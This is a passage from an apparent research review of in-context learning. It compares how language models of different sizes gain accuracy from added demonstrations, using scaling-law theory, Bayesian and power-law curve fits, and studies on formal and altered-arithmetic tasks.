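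Depth is another reason to expect large models to resist distraction. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put true but misleading sentences in front of a question. GPT-2 normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". After two repetitions of "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball", the 12-layer version answered "basketball". The 24-layer version switched to "basketball" only after eight repetitions, and the 36-layer version after 11.

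The proposed explanation is that each layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from what the model learned in training. A deeper model takes more, smaller steps, so misleading examples move it less far from that starting point. The bound on its error falls as (1 − a/L)^L rises, where L is the number of layers and a grows with the number of misleading examples. This expression soon levels off. For a = 0.5, it rises from 0.50 with one layer to 0.600 with 12, but only to 0.604 with 36. If a doesn't otherwise depend on depth, the theory can't account for the large difference between the GPT-2 models, which also differ in width.

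Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, come closest to asking which models gain more from added demonstrations. They find the answer depends on whether the inputs have the same statistics in every prompt. If they do, a model can memorize those statistics during training, and a single layer is enough when the prompt is long. Extra layers then help only with short prompts, where the few examples are unrepresentative.

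When features are independent and equally strong and labels are noise-free, a very deep model makes no error once it has as many demonstrations as there are numbers in each input. A one-layer model with 20-number inputs still misses 51% of the signal after 20 demonstrations, 9.5% after 200 and 1% after 2,000, according to Li, Rawat and Oymak's formula. The small model therefore starts behind the large one and gradually catches up.

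If the directions of the inputs change from prompt to prompt, memorizing them doesn't help, and depth is useful at any prompt length. When the strength of the inputs' directions falls off as a power law, Bordelon and colleagues find that the error is approximately a sum of four terms, one each for training time, width, depth and the number of demonstrations. They derive each term by letting the other three resources grow without limit, so the sum is only a guide when more than one resource is limited. If the sum held exactly, extra demonstrations would reduce every model's error by the same amount, and the gap between sizes would never close. This case seems closer to that of language models, whose inputs vary widely from prompt to prompt, and it gives no reason to expect a small model to catch up with a larger one.

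## Fitted learning curves: starting point, speed and final level

The theories of regression networks derive a learning curve from the network's structure. Researchers can also measure a curve and fit an equation to it, with separate constants for its starting point, speed and final level. Comparing two models' constants should then show which of the three explains a gap in accuracy.

### The power law

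Researchers usually fit these curves with a power law, which has long been used to describe how language models improve with context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a model's loss on a token falls as a power of the token's position in the text, and that larger models improve more quickly over the early tokens. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) adds a constant for the loss that no amount of context removes. In its 70B model, doubling the context cut the loss above that constant by about 30%. Larger models had larger exponents.

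For demonstrations, the same equation is

loss = C·n^(−α) + K,

where n is now the total number of demonstrations and the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives the right answer. K is the loss that remains however long the prompt gets, so the final probability is e^(−K). C is the removable loss left after one demonstration, and α sets how quickly it disappears. With C = 1, α = 0.5 and K = 0.1, the probability of the right answer is 33% after one demonstration, 55% after four and 82% after 100, and it approaches 90%.

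The exponent is easier to interpret as a percentage. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) converts it into the change in error each time the number of examples doubles. In one of its fits, error falls by 5.9% per doubling, so halving the error would take about 2,700 times as many examples. That fit has no constant K, so it implies that error keeps falling toward zero.

The power law has no finite starting point, because n^(−α) is infinite when n is zero, which would make the probability of a right answer zero without demonstrations. A "bounded" version replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This makes the loss finite when n is zero. Neither equation explains why a model learns at one speed rather than another.

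### Deriving a law from Bayes' theorem

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, derived an equation from an assumption about what the model is doing. They treat it as a learner that knows several possible tasks and uses the demonstrations to work out which one it faces. A prompt that pairs countries with cities, for instance, might be asking for capitals or for largest cities. The derivation has three steps:

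1. Before any demonstration, the model gives each task m a prior probability ρₘ. The priors add up to one.
2. Task m gives the output shown in a demonstration a probability pₘ. After each demonstration, the model multiplies its belief in every task by that task's pₘ, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one. After n demonstrations, its belief in task m is proportional to ρₘpₘⁿ.
3. To predict the next output, the model averages the tasks' probabilities pₘ, weighted by its updated beliefs.

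The probability of the next correct output is therefore

P(n) = (sum of ρₘ pₘ^(n+1)) / (sum of ρₘ pₘ^n),

where both sums run over all tasks. The extra factor of pₘ in the numerator comes from step 3.

A real demonstration may count as more or less than one update, because demonstrations usually span several tokens and some are more informative than others. For example, "Australia, Canberra" shows that the task is to name capitals rather than largest cities, which "Spain, Madrid" leaves unclear. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by an efficiency, E. (They write it as K, but the power law already uses that letter.) If E is 0.5, two demonstrations have the effect of one update.

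In the simplest version of the law, every wrong task gives the right answer the same probability r, and the right task gives it probability q. If ρ is the prior of the right task, then

P(n) = [ρq^(En+1) + (1 − ρ)r^(En+1)] / [ρq^(En) + (1 − ρ)r^(En)].

The starting point is ρq + (1 − ρ)r. The final level is q, because with enough demonstrations the probability assigned to the right task approaches 1. The speed depends on E and on the ratio of q to r, since tasks that make very different predictions are easier to tell apart.

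The proof is exact only if all the demonstrations are identical, which they never are in practice. The law also describes only what Pan and colleagues call task recognition. Under this law, demonstrations change the probability the model assigns to each task but not q, so they can't make the model better at the task itself.

### Two models that end up together

Suppose a large and a small model both give the right task a prior probability of 0.1, and give the right answer a probability of 0.3 under the wrong task. The large model has an efficiency of 0.5 and a final level of 0.90, while the small model has an efficiency of 0.1 and a final level of 0.88.

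| Demonstrations | Large model's belief in the right task | Small model's belief | Large model's P(n) | Small model's P(n) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 15% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 96% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 100% | 49% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 100% | 89% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

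The odds on the right task start at 1 to 9, and each demonstration multiplies them by (q/r)^E. That factor is 1.73 for the large model and 1.11 for the small one, so the large model reaches even odds after four demonstrations and the small one after about 20.

The gap between the two models grows from zero to 44 points, then shrinks to two. It shrinks because both models have identified the task, so more demonstrations no longer help. The small model is still five times less efficient at learning from demonstrations, and the gap would reappear on a new task. The remaining two points come from the difference in final level, so adding demonstrations would not remove them.

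A higher prior shifts the curve to the left by a fixed amount, whereas higher efficiency compresses the whole curve. If the small model's prior for the right task were 0.3 instead of 0.1, for example, the probability it assigns to that task would reach any given level about 13 demonstrations sooner.

These curves show the probability of the right answer, but most experiments report accuracy. If every question in the example had two possible answers, accuracy would jump from 0% to 100% when that probability passed 50%, which happens at three demonstrations for the large model and 15 for the small one. Questions vary in difficulty, so accuracy rises more gradually, but a gap in accuracy can still open and close at different numbers of demonstrations than a gap in probability.

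### Why the curve can't fall

Each demonstration shifts belief toward tasks that gave its output a high probability, so the average in step 3 can only rise or stay level. The slope of P(n) is E times the covariance between pₘ and ln pₘ across tasks, weighted by the current beliefs. Since ln pₘ increases with pₘ, that covariance is never negative. The power law can't describe a decline either, as long as C and α are positive.

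Llama 70B's fall of 8.3 points on Banking77 must therefore have a cause that the Bayesian law does not cover, such as difficulty with very long prompts. Under the law, greater sensitivity to correct demonstrations makes a model level off sooner and then stay there, so the law does not support the explanation from Upasani and colleagues that a high-capacity model is too sensitive to its demonstrations.

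### Transformers with one to 16 layers

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers they trained themselves, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. The training text came in equal shares from five hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Each test prompt contained many short strings from one of the five. The transformer had to predict the last symbol of each string, which meant working out which process had produced the strings.

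Only transformers with at least three layers learned from the prompt. In those, the fitted efficiency roughly increased with depth, so deeper models learned faster. It also increased with the length of the strings, as expected if longer strings carry more evidence. The fitted priors were noisy but close to equal, matching the equal shares in training. Both results suggest that the constants measure roughly what they are supposed to measure in the theory.

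The increase in efficiency is weaker evidence about size, because Arora and colleagues found it in models that had all trained for the same number of steps. They later concluded that this leaves small models undertrained and exaggerates some effects of size. When they trained every model with the same amount of computation, the difference in validation loss between three-layer and 16-layer models shrank from 0.050 to 0.011. Some of the difference in learning speed may therefore reflect incomplete training. Wen and colleagues' flipped-label results also suggest this, since the large models' advantage disappeared at equal computation.

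To compare their law with its competitors, Arora and colleagues fitted each to part of every learning curve and predicted the rest. Besides the two power laws, they included a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of n. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average probability, for models with equal training computation:

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
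|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All (error on the same data) | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Given only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian law predicts the rest best, which would be useful to someone deciding whether a longer prompt is worth the cost. With 10% of the curve, the ordinary power law is slightly better, and from 20% onwards the four laws perform almost equally well. A good fit is therefore little evidence that the transformers update beliefs over tasks, since equations that don't assume belief updating fit equally well.

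### Seven models from 1 to 405 billion parameters

Arora and colleagues then fitted the same equations to seven instruction-tuned models, three from Google's Gemma family and four from Llama, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Two of the tests measured ordinary capabilities: in CREAK, the model judges whether statements about people, places and things are true, and in LogiQA, it answers multiple-choice questions that require logical reasoning about a passage. For every model and test, they built 50 prompts, each with as many demonstrations as would fit in 4,000 tokens for Gemma or about 8,000 for Llama.

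The typical error was about 7% on CREAK and 12% on LogiQA for all four equations. For each model, the equations' errors differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on either test. So the equations were about equally accurate for real models, as they were on synthetic data.

However, Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of every prompt because many models got worse there. That is reasonable for describing how models learn, but it removes the data that could have contradicted the equations. On Banking77, the 70B also got worse in the last part of the window, at a length 16 times that of these prompts. The base version of Llama 8B, which they examined separately, also got worse with more demonstrations, which none of the four equations can reproduce.

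The fits to the seven models also don't settle whether larger models learn faster, because Arora and colleagues list efficiencies for only one size, Llama 8B. Even there, the base and instruction-tuned versions differ erratically:

| Test | Version of Llama 8B | Efficiency | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | base | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| CREAK | instruction-tuned | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| LogiQA | base | 0.03 | 0.23 |
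| LogiQA | instruction-tuned | 1.54 | 0.39 |

On CREAK, the base version is almost twice as efficient as the tuned version, but it levels off barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On LogiQA, the tuned version is 46 times as efficient as the base version, but that ratio is unreliable. The base version ends up no better than guessing among four options, and a curve that rises so little contains almost no information about speed.

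Speed depends on the task in other fits too. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses 12 versions of Llama 2 to fit one equation that predicts performance from training computation and prompt length. The first few demonstrations helped most and later ones added little, but models made better use of additional demonstrations in arithmetic than in common-sense reasoning or translation.

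### How firmly a curve fixes its constants

Even a well-measured curve may not determine the efficiency. In the worked example, the large model has a prior of 0.1, a wrong-task probability of 0.3 and an efficiency of 0.5. A learner with a prior of 0.21, a wrong-task probability of 0.2 and an efficiency of 0.27 has a curve within three percentage points of the large model's at every number of demonstrations. The large model is almost twice as efficient, but errors of the size that Arora and colleagues report for real models could easily hide the difference between the curves. The final level is much easier to estimate if the prompt is long enough to reach it.

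The efficiency may not be constant, either. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* keeps the Bayesian framework but lets the evidence grow as n^(1−α) instead of in proportion to n, so each demonstration counts for less than the one before. Differences in speed therefore take many more demonstrations to overcome. If α were 0.5, a model that drew a fifth as much evidence from its demonstrations would need 25 times as many to become equally certain, compared with five times as many under the original law. The three models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show an effect of size.

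A more direct test of Bayesian updating is to show a model a series of coin flips and compare its probabilities for the next flip with the coin's true bias. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), three flips improved the predictions significantly, but even after 100 flips they did not fully match a biased coin. Larger models were no better at this, and a 12-billion-parameter model was usually further off than smaller models in the same family. The results on this simple task give no sign that larger models learn more efficiently.

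### A common start and different speeds

Speed is easiest to isolate when all models start from the same place. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, managed this with 100 hidden rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. They wrote the two bit values as two randomly chosen digits, so that a model would not recognize the strings as binary. They tested five base models from the Qwen3 family, all trained on 36 trillion tokens, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. The last column is the slope of that line, calculated from their published accuracies:

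| Parameters | 1 demonstration | 128 demonstrations | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.4% | 23.6% | 1.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 13.1% | 28.5% | 2.0 |
| 4 billion | 13.5% | 29.4% | 2.2 |
| 8 billion | 13.5% | 32.2% | 2.9 |
| 14 billion | 14.0% | 33.8% | 3.1 |

The starting points are nearly equal, but the learning speed almost triples from the smallest model to the largest. Neither a higher starting point nor a ceiling on accuracy can explain this increase. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two to four points, so models of neighboring sizes are hard to tell apart, but the overall trend is clear.

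This is better evidence than any of Arora and colleagues' fits that larger models learn faster, although the larger models may have done better partly because they cope better with an unfamiliar format. Even the 14B model copied a string unchanged in only 12.5% of trials, whereas Qwen3 models easily learn to do this when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

A straight line also has no final level, so the fit can't predict whether the small models would eventually catch up. The largest model was still about ten points ahead of the smallest with 128 demonstrations, and much longer prompts are impossible because there are only 256 eight-bit strings.

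Breslow and colleagues ran the same test on Evo2, a family of models trained on DNA, with nucleotides in place of digits. These models started at about the same accuracy as Qwen3, and the 7B model learned faster than the 1B. But the 40B model learned no faster than the 7B. With 128 demonstrations they scored 41.1% and 41.0%, although the larger model had also trained on almost four times as much data.

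## Four models on formal tasks with up to 100 examples

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) found that the accuracies of four models moved closer together as the number of demonstrations in the prompt grew. The Qwen3 models that Breslow and colleagues tested did the opposite, starting level and then diverging. De Wynter's study is the broadest evidence for such a narrowing, with nine tasks, up to 100 demonstrations per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. De Wynter concludes that once a prompt contains enough demonstrations, accuracy depends little on which model is used.

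### Nine tasks with exact rules

In each task, a rule determines the right answer and a program generates the inputs, which are therefore unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. In the parity task, a model has to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. The right label is 1 for "0110", which has two zeros, and 0 for "0100", which has three. In the reversal task, a "#" separates two sequences of deliberately odd symbols, and the model has to determine whether the second sequence is the first backwards. For example, "gfx % chtte # chtte % gfx" is a correct reversal, but "gfx % chtte # gfx % chtte" is not.

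The other seven tasks are:

| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does "abcabb" occur in this string of a's, b's and c's? |
| Stack | Do these additions and removals turn one string into the other? |
| Hamiltonian path | Does this path visit every point of a network exactly once? |
| Maze completion | Do these few moves join two parts of a path through a maze? |
| Maze solution | Does this longer list of moves solve the maze? |
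| Vending machine, verification | Do these payments and purchases leave the stated balance? |
| Vending machine, sum | What balance do they leave? |

All the tasks except the last have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. De Wynter deliberately made about 5% of the labels wrong. If a model had learned a rule perfectly, its answers would differ from those labels and it would score about 95%. A much higher score would suggest that it had memorized the data.

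The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, all instruction-tuned. They received 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples in five main types of prompt. One contained only examples. The others added a description of the task, the description plus the program that generated the data, instructions improved by an automatic search, or worked-out reasoning in every example.

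The type of prompt matters because the descriptions include the rule. For parity, the rule is that the label is 1 if the number of zeros is even. A model given this rule doesn't have to infer it from the demonstrations, so the demonstrations can only help it apply the rule or answer in the right form. Prompts with only demonstrations are therefore the clearest test of task learning.

### What the slopes measure

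The models' average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 examples on seven of the nine tasks. On four of those, it peaked at 100, the largest number tested, so it might have kept rising with more.

To measure improvement, de Wynter fitted a straight line to each model's average accuracy across the shot counts. The paper gives no unit for the slopes, but they only make sense as percentage points per step between tested shot counts, for example from 20 demonstrations to 50. The steepest slope in the main results is 12.8, which would add up to an impossible 1,280 points after 100 demonstrations if it were the gain per demonstration.

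De Wynter measured the narrowing with a second set of fits, using the standard deviation of the models' accuracies at each shot count, which is roughly how far a typical model is from the average. The fitted line had a slope of −2.6 ± 0.5, so the spread shrank by 2.6 points per step, or around 15 points between the shortest and longest prompts.

That is a large fall, but it says nothing about why the models converged. The early gaps were widest with the prompts that contained only demonstrations and with an extra type in which random words replaced the instructions. With worked-out reasoning, the spread changed little. The slopes for individual models also differ sharply between types of prompt:

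| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 12.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| With description | 3.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| With description and program | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| With optimized instructions | 6.1 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| With worked-out reasoning | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Average | 5.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 |

De Wynter reports that Mixtral improved the most with more demonstrations. This is true on average and in prompts that explain the task. But in prompts with only demonstrations, where the model has to infer the task, Mixtral improved the least, and GPT-4 Turbo improved more than three times as fast.

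### Answers in the wrong form

De Wynter counted any answer in the wrong form as an error. Except when the prompt included worked-out reasoning, replies could be at most three tokens long, so a model that began with "The correct label is" reached the limit before giving the label.

Wrong answers alone probably don't explain some of the lowest averages. A model that guessed on the eight two-way tasks and got every vending machine sum wrong would average 44%. With only demonstrations, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 28% over all shot counts, while Phi-3.5 and Mixtral averaged 50%. GPT-4 Turbo is unlikely to be worse than chance at recognizing an even number of zeros, so it probably often replied with something other than a 0 or a 1 until the prompt had enough demonstrations to make the task clear.

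Mixtral seems to have had the same problem when the prompt described the task. A line with its average of 48% and slope of 8.2 starts at around 25%, far below what guessing would score. De Wynter notes that descriptions without examples rarely led to poor results except with Mixtral. So both of the steepest improvements started from scores low enough to suggest that many answers were unusable.

One of de Wynter's control experiments shows how much learning the answer format can raise accuracy, although the paper doesn't use it for that purpose. GPT-4o received data with random labels in both the prompt and the test. Such data contain no rule to learn, so a model that answers in the right format should score about 50% with any number of demonstrations. When the prompt included a description of the task, GPT-4o averaged 49%, with a slope of 0.1. With only demonstrations, its accuracy rose by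 7.7 points per step, compared with 12.7 on the same eight tasks with the real labels. Learning to answer with a 0 or a 1 could therefore account for about three fifths of GPT-4o's improvement in prompts with only demonstrations.

De Wynter also separated the two kinds of error directly by leaving out the unusable answers and recalculating the averages:

| Prompt | All answers | Usable answers only |
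|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 43% | 53% |
| With description | 53% | 56% |
| With description and program | 53% | 58% |
| With optimized instructions | 52% | 57% |
| With worked-out reasoning | 46% | 56% |

The gap between the best and worst types of prompt halves, from ten points to five. The average improvement per step falls only from 5.4 points to 4.7, so most of the benefit of extra demonstrations remains. De Wynter writes that the models still visibly converged in the prompts with only demonstrations, but gives no new figure to set beside the −2.6. The share of the narrowing that comes from format is therefore unknown. (The recalculation has a weakness of its own. If a model gives only a few usable answers, those may be the easy questions.)

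Other instruction-tuned models also owe much of their early gain to format. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tested four of them on nine classification datasets and sorted the answers into three kinds. An answer could be outside the permitted labels, such as "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" are allowed. It could be a permitted label in a form the scorer didn't recognize, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment". Or it could be valid. They then split the gain from five demonstrations into three parts:

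- right answers gained because the model now used a permitted label;
- right answers gained because it now wrote the label in a recognized form;
- valid answers that changed from wrong to right, minus those that changed from right to wrong.

The first two parts were positive for every model on every dataset, and they made up a large share of the total. The third was erratic, and on each dataset it was negative for at least one model, because the demonstrations made about as many right answers wrong as they corrected. When Long and colleagues instead listed the allowed labels in the instruction, the models did about as well as with demonstrations.

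Format doesn't account for everything, though. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests seven models on questions about civil time. Without demonstrations, a Llama model produced no usable answers. It got 36.8% right with two demonstrations and 42.2% with eight, but many of its well-formed answers were still wrong. Between four and eight demonstrations, Phi-4 improved from 41.0% to 46.4%, while Mistral went from 36.0% to 35.8%. The gap between these two models widened, whereas de Wynter's models converged over a much larger range of demonstrations.

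### Gaps that remain at 50 or 100 demonstrations

If the model hardly mattered once there were enough demonstrations, the best scores should be close. De Wynter lists the highest accuracy that each model reached on each task with any prompt:

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 | Mixtral | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Vending machine, sum | 18% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 5 |
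| Hamiltonian path | 93% | 92% | 86% | 85% | 8 |
| Maze solution | 70% | 61% | 66% | 60% | 10 |
| Maze completion | 83% | 72% | 79% | 81% | 11 |
| Parity | 76% | 90% | 83% | 83% | 14 |
| Vending machine, verification | 94% | 90% | 84% | 78% | 16 |
| Reversal | 71% | 77% | 54% | 55% | 23 |
| Stack | 86% | 92% | 66% | 76% | 26 |

The models performed most alike on the easiest and hardest tasks. All of them solved pattern matching, where wrong labels limited accuracy to about 95%, and none learned to calculate the vending machine's balance. We can infer little from either result about how well the models learn from demonstrations.

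On reversal, GPT-4o reached 77%, while Phi-3.5 and Mixtral never got far above guessing, even though each was tried with dozens of combinations of prompt and shot count. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about two points, so chance can't explain a gap of 23 points. A simple classifier that labels a string according to its most similar training examples scored 72% after training on 2,000 strings, so the task can be partly learned without a language model.

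These best scores may come from different prompts and shot counts, so they don't directly measure the spread at 100 demonstrations. De Wynter's averages are a closer measure. On reversal, the best average was 61% with 100 worked-out demonstrations, and the standard deviation between models was 11 points. On stack, it was 73% with 50 such demonstrations, and the standard deviation was 14 points. On parity, with 100 demonstrations and optimized instructions, the standard deviation was only 3 points. The models therefore converge on some tasks but not others, which the average slope of −2.6 doesn't show.

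Even the averages for reversal and stack leave out Mixtral. Its context window holds 32,000 tokens, a quarter of what the other three models accept, so some of the longest prompts didn't fit. De Wynter excludes these failures from the averages, which avoids penalizing Mixtral for its smaller window but changes which models and tasks contribute as the prompts get longer. Part of any narrowing, and part of Mixtral's steep slope, could come from this change rather than from learning.

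### Different models, but not different sizes of one model

Comparing the four models also can't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many parameters GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have. The other two, Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral, are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several sub-networks called experts and use only some of them for each token. Their size can therefore mean either the number of parameters stored or the number active for each token. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) puts Phi-3.5-MoE at 42 billion parameters, with 6.6 billion active. For Mixtral, *MELINOE* (2026) lists 46.7 billion and 12.9 billion. So Mixtral stores about as many parameters as Phi-3.5-MoE but uses about twice as many for each token.

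Mixtral's best scores average 70.3% over the nine tasks and Phi-3.5's average 69.8%. Different companies trained the two models on different data, so these similar averages don't show that the number of active parameters is unimportant.

Two other experiments on formal languages make cleaner comparisons, but they support different conclusions. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) supports de Wynter's reading. Its tasks use randomly generated automata, simple machines that move between three hidden states as they read the letters a, b and c, and output a 0 or a 1 after each letter. The prompt shows 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, and the model must predict the 30th. Unusable answers don't count, which removes most of the format problem.

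| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 88.7% | 88.3% |

The differences are no larger than the margins of error. A ceiling on scores can't explain this, because a program that looks up what followed the last five symbols earlier in the sequence scored 93.5%. When the models instead had to complete a string after seeing 30 valid ones, the smaller Llama models did better by two to three points and the larger Qwen model by three. These scores offer little evidence of a general advantage for size, but they don't show whether the models improve at the same rate with more examples, because Gupta and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed.

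In the other experiment, the choice of model mattered a great deal. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters up to 32 strings from an invented grammar, without instructions. They scored each model on the chance that it gave a random new grammatical string a higher probability than a random string containing one error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models didn't have to write an answer, so format errors couldn't occur.

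Average scores by family ranged from 0.78 for Qwen to 0.59 for Llama 3. Size predicted the results poorly across families. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored at least 0.75, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored below 0.6. Within families, the largest model did best in Qwen, Pythia and Llama 2, but Mistral's 7B model beat its 12B model. All 18 models scored above 0.99 when Ghosh and colleagues trained them on the strings instead of putting the strings in the prompt, so all of them could learn the grammar, but they differed in how much of it they could learn from a prompt.

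The choice of symbols explains some of this. Qwen2.5-7B learned the same grammar less well when the grammar was written in tokens that were rare in the model's training. How often a model has seen a given token varies between companies, so a task that looks neutral may favor one company's model. De Wynter's odd symbols could have the same effect. Reversal uses the oddest ones and has one of the largest gaps.

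### Test inputs unlike the demonstrations

A model that has learned a rule should still be able to apply it when the inputs look different. De Wynter's programs generate each symbol with set probabilities. Across five test sets, those probabilities shifted by 0 to 0.85, while the rule and the demonstrations stayed the same. The inputs often became longer too. The average reversal string grew from 86 to 567 characters, and the average pattern-matching string from 40 to 179.

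Accuracy fell in all four models as the test sets became less familiar, by an average of 0.6 points per step. Over all four steps, GPT-4o lost about 5 points, Phi-3.5 about 3, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral between 1 and 2. Accuracy fell more with worked-out reasoning, and GPT-4o lost about 11 points.

The limit on reply length may explain why the stronger model lost more accuracy, so the loss doesn't establish that it learned something narrower. Worked-out answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long, and a model that goes through a string symbol by symbol needs more tokens for a longer string. When de Wynter left out unusable answers, the extra losses from worked-out reasoning became hard to see. Mixtral also had less accuracy to lose, since its average was closer to chance.

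An older paper, *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, compares models of different sizes from four families, including OPT and Codex, on tasks that turn sentences into formal commands or queries. Accuracy was lower when the demonstrations and the test came from different parts of a dataset, but the relative drop tended to be smaller in larger models, contrary to what GPT-4o's losses suggest.

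## Other size comparisons, including tasks where small models gain more or never learn

The gaps between De Wynter's four models narrowed as their prompts grew, but small models can also fall further behind. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models up to 512 demonstrations of arithmetic with altered rules. The two smallest models learned nothing useful, while OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 20% to 88%. In several studies with much shorter prompts, small models gained the most points, but they usually started far behind, and some of them mainly learned how to answer.

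### Arithmetic with altered rules

One of the altered rules reverses the digits of every number. To solve 123 + 10, a model has to add 321 and 01, which gives 322, and reverse that to get 223. Other rules add a constant to every answer, swap two digits wherever they occur, or make "+" mean multiplication. There are nine types of rule. All the demonstrations in a prompt follow the same rule, which the model has to work out because the prompt doesn't state it. O'Brien and colleagues tested each model on five sets of 405 problems and let it reason step by step before answering.

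| Model | 0 | 8 | 64 | 512 | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.0% | 29.4% | 31.7% | 31.0% | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.7% | 33.0% | 45.2% | 49.4% | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7% | 42.3% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 31.5 |
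| GPT-5 nano | 18.9% | 61.5% | 64.3% | 65.3% | 46.4 |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 67.9 |

Most models start near 20% because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to 400 of the 2,025 problems. For example, if the rule swaps the digits 1 and 2, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20. The sum is 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, which is also the ordinary answer. A model that ignores the demonstrations and adds correctly therefore scores 19.8%.

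The 1.5B model never beat that score. The 0.5B model did worse, partly because many of its answers were unreadable. The share of its answers that were unreadable fell from 61.5% without demonstrations to 20.1% with 32, so the model did learn the answer format from the prompt. It did not learn the rule, since it also gave the ordinary answer most often with 32 demonstrations.

With no examples in the prompt, the Qwen models from 1.5B upwards score within three points of each other, so none starts with much of an advantage. Larger models generally gain more by all four measures. The exception is the 32B model, which beat the 72B at all three shot counts above zero.

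The 3B model trailed the 72B by 11.5 points with eight demonstrations and by 20.3 with 512. The 7B stayed about 12 points behind, while the 14B cut its gap to the 72B from 7.9 points to 1.9. The 14B's narrowing gap wasn't a ceiling effect, because GPT-5 scored far higher on the same problems. So a model can nearly catch up with one five times its size on a task that a smaller model barely learns.

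GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano gained most of their accuracy from the first few demonstrations. O'Brien and colleagues describe a plateau from around 32 demonstrations. That fits GPT-5 nano, which gained one point between 64 and 512 demonstrations. GPT-5 gained another 3.9 points over the same range, about three times the variation between its test sets. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, and both reason at length before answering, so their lead over Qwen isn't evidence about parameter count.

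### Two scores for the same prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also report that the 72B model, given 512 demonstrations, scores 51.3% on all the problems and 44.1% excluding the 400 that ordinary arithmetic also solves. Without demonstrations, the model scores 0% on the remaining problems, so its gain from 512 demonstrations is 44.1 points on those problems, compared with 31.5 on the full set.

The paper's verifier didn't cause the drop either. A few demonstrations often fit several rules, and the verifier also accepts an answer based on an unintended rule, if that rule fits every demonstration. This can only raise a score. It raised GPT-5's by 59 points with one demonstration but made almost no difference with 16 or more.

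### Forgetting what a plus sign means

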